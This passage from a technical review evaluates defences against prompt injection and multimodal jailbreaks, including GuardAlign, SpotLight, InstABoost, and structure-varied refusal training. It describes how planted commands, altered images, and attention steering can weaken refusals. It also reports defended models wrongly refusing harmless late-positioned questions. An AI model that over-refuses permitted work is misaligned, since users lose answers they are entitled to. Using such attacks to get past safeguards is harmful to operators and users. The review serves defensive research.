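The effect on ordinary answers is a bigger concern. The 88-token explanation at the end of Gemini's prompt seems to have lowered the quality score of summaries from 0.29 to 0.20, and that loss would affect every harmless email as well as the few with attacks. A short, specific warning might do less damage, but the quality tests didn't include the one that worked well on Gemini 2.0. Developers who try a second copy should measure wrong refusals and answer quality as well as how often attacks succeed.

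It also matters whether the software inserts the copy into the data or as a separate system instruction. The sandwich sentence goes into the data, where an attacker can write a similar one. Shi and colleagues instead added theirs as a separate system instruction, which gives the model a way to distinguish the operator's text from the email's. In the tenant's assistant, a reminder pasted at the bottom of the last web passage would look like part of the web page.

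An operator also doesn't need the second copy in every prompt. The software can detect when it has added an email, a web page or an uploaded document, and include the second copy only then. Chen, Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about DefensiveTokens, which developers can leave out when security matters less than the quality of the answers.

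## Can a defence strengthen attention to safety instructions or remove the bias?

Defences can strengthen attention to safety instructions or reduce the bias to some extent. Some researchers have raised a model's attention to safety text while the model runs, and others have trained models to refuse harmful requests wherever the image appears. Both approaches reduced harmful answers in tests on vision-language models. But the main multimodal test of raised attention doesn't separate the effect of raising attention from the effect of the safety text itself. Some trained models also learned to refuse whatever came late in the prompt, even when it was harmless.

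### How GuardAlign works

*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training-free defence for vision-language models. It blanks out suspicious parts of the image, then adds a safety text to the prompt and raises the attention that text receives.

To screen the image, GuardAlign uses CLIP to compare each patch with phrases about unsafe content, in categories such as violence and privacy. The cost of matching a patch to a phrase is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so a close match is cheap. Each patch and each phrase has a weight, and a method called optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match all the patch weights to the phrase weights. The score of patch *m* is

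$$d(m) = \sum_i \sum_n T_i(m,n)\, C_i(m,n),$$

where $T_i(m,n)$ is the amount of the patch's weight matched to phrase *n* of category *i*, and $C_i(m,n)$ is the cost. GuardAlign blanks out every patch with a score of 0.42 or less.

The safety text, called a prefix, is part of the prompt rather than the response. It tells the model to answer in a harmless, ethical, legal and responsible way, and suggests that the answer begin with "As an AI assistant". Those suggested words are the only part of the prefix that would appear in the response.

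The prefix's exact place in the prompt is less clear. Zhu and colleagues say they put it before the user's request, but its wording refers to "the above QUESTION", as if it came after. The prefix has to come before the request for their method to work, because the method raises attention from the request's tokens to the prefix, and the causal mask would block that attention if the prefix came later. In their notation the image precedes all the text, so the prefix probably sits between the image and the question, not at the start of the prompt.

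They added the attention step because LLaVA's attention to the prefix declined in deeper layers. The model sometimes began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer after a word such as "However". The prefix may have kept its influence despite the decline in attention, since the question's tokens could already have absorbed its content.

### Scaling a score can lower attention

In the middle layers, GuardAlign changes the score *z* between a request token and a prefix token, before softmax, to

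$$\hat z = z + \gamma\, m\, z,$$

where γ is the strength of the change and *m* is a mask that selects which scores to change.

Suppose γ is 0.5, *m* is 1, and the request token can attend to only one other token, with a score of 0. A prefix score of 2 becomes 3, and its attention weight rises from 0.88 to 0.95. But a prefix score of −2 becomes −3, and its weight falls from 0.12 to 0.05. Multiplying a negative score by 1.5 makes it more negative, so the safety text would lose attention in the heads where it had the least.

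The printed formula avoids this by defining the mask as

$$m = \max(0,\, q \cdot k),$$

where *q* is the request token's query and *k* is the prefix token's key. If their dot product is negative, *m* is zero and the score of −2 stays at −2. GuardAlign therefore doesn't reduce attention to the prefix in such heads, but it doesn't increase it either. Adding a constant of 1 to both scores would raise the weights to 0.95 and 0.27.

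The same definition causes a different problem for positive scores, because *m* then equals the dot product instead of 1. If queries and keys have four entries, a score of 2 corresponds to a dot product of 4, and the new score is 2 + 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 6. The prefix would then get 99.8% of the attention. The effect would be even larger in real models, which have much longer queries and keys. Zhu and colleagues describe the mask as selecting pairs of tokens, so they may have set *m* to 1 for positive scores and 0 otherwise.

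They tested values of γ from 1.05 to 1.25. Even with a simple switch, a γ of 1.2 would raise a score of 2 to 4.4. If they instead multiplied the score by γ, the result would be only 2.4. Anyone reproducing the method would need the code to know which version produced the results.

### What GuardAlign achieved

Zhu and colleagues say their main evaluation covers six models, but their results list seven. These are the percentages of unsafe answers on SPA-VL, a benchmark with 265 harmful requests about images, judged by another language model. ETA is an earlier defence that also screens images and adds a safety prefix.

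| Model | No defence | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.8% | 15.1% | 11.4% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.8% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.6% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 23.0% | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.9% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 7.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The paper's headline claim, a reduction of "up to 39%", matches the relative difference between ETA (16.98%) and GuardAlign (10.31%) for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is about 18 of the 265 answers. Compared with no defence, GuardAlign's reduction for that model is 78%.

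The results also depend on how attacks are scored. When Zhu and colleagues instead counted every answer without a stock refusal or similar phrase as a successful attack, the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 72.5% without a defence, 38.9% with ETA and 32.7% with GuardAlign. GuardAlign's rate was only 16% lower than ETA's in relative terms.

The defence didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary questions about images. On the VQAv2 benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 78.51% to 79.21%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that masking misleading patches and stabilising attention also help with ordinary tasks. They measured accuracy and helpfulness but not refusals of harmless requests, which could rise if the model paid more attention to a safety text.

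The ablation, in which the researchers switched parts of the defence off, gives these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Parts in use | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.04% | 7.64 |
| Attention step only | 32.12% | 8.05 |
| Attention step and image screening | 10.31% | 8.63 |

The attention step lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, and adding the screening lowered it by another 22. There is no result for the screening alone, so we can't tell how much the attention step adds once the image has been screened.

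The ablation also has no result for the prefix without extra attention. The 46.04% baseline is for the ordinary model, so the 14-point drop could come from the prefix's words, the raised attention or both. Raising γ from 1.05 to 1.20 lowered the rate from 10.63% to 10.31%, a difference of less than one answer in 265. A test with γ at zero would show whether a small increase in attention is already enough or the increase hardly matters.

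Zhu and colleagues also altered images to hide harmful content from the screening. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 69% to 90% of these attacks without a defence, and to 2% to 4% with GuardAlign. On unaltered images from the same benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, the rate with GuardAlign was higher, at 9.65%. An effective attack on GuardAlign should raise the rate above that, so the lower rates are weak evidence that it can resist attackers who know how it works.

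GuardAlign adds only five minutes to the SPA-VL test, which takes 37 minutes without a defence and two and a half hours with ETA. But its attention step requires access to the model's internal scores, so a developer who uses a model through a company's service can't apply it. The screening step can still run on its own, but in Gemini 2.5 Flash it raised the average safety score on SPA-VL only from 7.36 to 7.41.

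### Steering attention in text-only models

Other methods raise attention to any instruction a developer marks. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which raises attention to the instruction only when it falls below a target. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstABoost, which adds the same constant to the instruction's attention scores in every head and layer. Both papers compare their method with PASTA, an earlier method that reduces attention to everything except the instruction, but only in selected heads.

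Adding a constant *B* to a score multiplies its exponential by $e^B$ before softmax rescales the weights. The following table shows what each method would do in a single head where the instruction starts with 5% or 30% of the attention:

| Method | Change before rescaling | From 5% | From 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Multiply everything else by 0.01 | 84% | 98% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | Multiply the instruction by target ÷ current share, if below target | 9.5% | 30% |
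| InstABoost, multiplier 10 | Multiply the instruction by 10 | 34% | 81% |

Unlike GuardAlign's scaling, all three can raise attention to an instruction even where its score is negative.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight with a target of 10% on seven text-only models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told the models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, which contains both kinds of request, SpotLight raised the rate of refusing harmful requests by 6.2% on average. It also raised the rate of answering harmless requests by about 2% on average, though Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B answered slightly fewer of them. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request.

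Raising SpotLight's target made the models refuse more harmful requests but answer fewer harmless ones. The harmless requests were worded to look dangerous, so this result doesn't measure how often the models would refuse ordinary users.

The researchers also tested two models with the safety instruction before or after the request. Both did better with it before the request, and SpotLight helped in both positions. In some other placement trials, safety text worked better at the end, but those prompts contained planted commands or long runs of harmful examples, whereas here only the user's request competed with the instruction.

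SpotLight could fail if a developer marked the wrong tokens. In the earlier example, the first token receives 45% of the attention and the safety instruction 5%. If the developer marked the whole system prompt, SpotLight would measure 50%, which is far above the target, and do nothing. The developer would have to mark the instruction but not the first token, which is the attention sink. The marked text must also exclude anything an outsider wrote, because SpotLight would strengthen attention to that too.

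### Too much attention, or attention to the wrong instruction

Guardieiro and colleagues model instruction following as a competition between rules from the instruction and rules from the rest of the prompt. If *m* instruction rules and *k* competing rules apply at some step, adding *B* to the instruction's scores multiplies the strength needed to override it by about

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}.$$

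With one instruction rule, four competing rules and a multiplier $e^B$ of 10, this is 14/5, or 2.8. The boost also weakens harmless competing rules, such as the details of the user's question, so too large a boost can make the model ignore what the user asked.

They saw this when they told Llama-3-8B to sound sad and asked it to define art. SpotLight produced a sad answer about art with a target of 20%, but with a target of 40% the model only talked about its sadness. InstABoost still produced a sad definition of art at a multiplier of 19. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of only 10%, so the failure at 40% counts less against SpotLight.

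InstABoost raised the success rate on emotion tasks from 69% with a plain instruction to 88%, and on persona tasks from 86% to 92.5%. It made no clear difference on the toxicity task, where its success rate was 62%, compared with 64% for the plain instruction.

The largest gain was on the jailbreak tasks, from 0% with the plain instruction to 59%. But the score appears to count how often steering made the model answer harmful requests, so the gain doesn't seem to be a success for defence. That would explain why a random change to the model's internal vectors scored 83%, since such a change could disrupt refusals but would be unlikely to produce them. Attention steering strengthens whatever instruction someone marks, so a person running an open model could use it to weaken refusals as easily as to strengthen them.

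Constant steering may also not be ideal for vision-language models. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tasks, amplifying attention helped at the right moments but did harm when it lasted throughout the answer.

A defence can also reduce the influence of the image instead of strengthening the safety text. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this by adjusting the weights of image tokens while the model runs. It reports better resistance to multimodal jailbreaks and better results on ordinary tasks than existing defences. The method would also work for prompts without a safety instruction, but the results don't show whether attention to such an instruction matters.

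### Training a model to refuse in any structure

The second strategy changes the model itself, so that an image's position no longer affects whether the model refuses. Shayegani and colleagues found that moving an image to an unfamiliar place could weaken refusals. They trained three vision-language models on eight prompt structures, which differed in whether and where an image appeared and how the markers for the speakers' turns were arranged.

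The training set had 7,995 requests, about half of them harmful. The researchers trained the models to refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one in all eight structures, by minimising

$$\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} \sum_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x', \text{refusal}) + \sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} \sum_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x', \text{answer}),$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of eight versions of request *x*, *θ* is the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. Since harmful and harmless requests appear in every structure, the structure gives no clue about whether to refuse. The researchers also paired requests with images at random so that the picture gave no clue either.

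They trained small additional matrices in the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B, with the image in its usual place and in the latest position they tested:

| Model | Usual place, before training | Usual place, after | Latest position, before training | Latest position, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
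| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.2% | 0% | 31.7% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0% | 5.2% | 66.7% | 5.4% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 1.4% | 3.5% | 51.0% | 1.9% |

The large gap between positions in Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5 almost disappeared. Averaged over seven structures and both scoring methods, the rate fell from 21.3% to 0% for Qwen2-VL, from 75.0% to 2.6% for LLaVA and from 47.4% to 2.3% for Phi-3.5. On HarmBench, it fell from 31.6% to 0%, from 74.1% to 5.9% and from 49.8% to 5.4% for the same models in the same order.

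Part of this improvement must come from ordinary safety training, because LLaVA became much safer even when the image was in its usual place and the structure hadn't changed. To measure how much the varied structures added, researchers would have to train another copy on the same requests using only the usual structure. They would also have to test structures that weren't in the training, because Shayegani and colleagues trained and tested on the same eight.

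The effect on usefulness was mixed. With the image in its usual place, refusals of harmless text requests fell from 8.3% to 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and from 7.5% to 7.1% for Phi-3.5, but rose from 3.1% to 5.6% for LLaVA. Accuracy on VQAv2 stayed at about 82% for Qwen2-VL, rose from 62.9% to 71.9% for Phi-3.5, and fell from 67.9% to 63.1% for LLaVA. Shayegani and colleagues call LLaVA's drop minimal, but nearly 5 points could matter to users. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions from the same collection as the training data, so harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

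The training varied the position of the image, not the position of a safety instruction. It shows that a model can learn to refuse wherever the image is, but not that the model would follow an operator's rule equally well anywhere in the prompt.

### When a defence learns the wrong lesson about position

Training can also create a position bias. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied StruQ and SecAlign, which train text-only models to resist prompt injection. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and scored each answer separately. These are the results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

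| Model | Defence | First question correct | First refused | Second question correct | Second refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 68.0% | 0.5% | 62.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 60.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 55.0% | 3.5% | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 45.5% | 2.7% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 29.9% | 2.4% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 30.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 89.6% |

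Every defended model refused the second question far more often than the first. The same happened on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Llama-3 with StruQ refused 14% of the first questions and 66% of the second ones. When a prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ was more likely to refuse a question the later it appeared.

Li and colleagues argue that the models learned a shortcut because attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt. Suppose a training set has 500 prompts with one harmless task and 500 with a harmless task followed by an attack. A model that rejects every second instruction would handle all 1,000 prompts correctly without learning to recognise an attack. If the developers added 500 prompts with two harmless tasks, the same rule would work for only two thirds of the prompts, and the model would have to learn a better one.

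Shayegani and colleagues' training didn't cause widespread wrong refusals, perhaps because it included harmless requests in every structure. Refusing everything in an unusual structure would have increased the loss. Li and colleagues also suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, but they didn't test this.

A model trained with these defences is sometimes right to ignore a second task. StruQ teaches a model to follow instructions in one part of the prompt and treat another part as data. If the second question was in the data part, the developers may have intended the model to leave it unanswered. But a model that relies on position instead of the markers between these parts would also ignore a user's legitimate second request.

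A model that learns the shortcut of ignoring late instructions might also ignore the operator's own safety reminder at the end of the prompt, especially if the software inserts the reminder into the data. Li and colleagues didn't test this. To combine the two defences, developers could train the model on some prompts that end with genuine operator reminders and others that end with planted commands, so that it has to use the markers to tell them apart.
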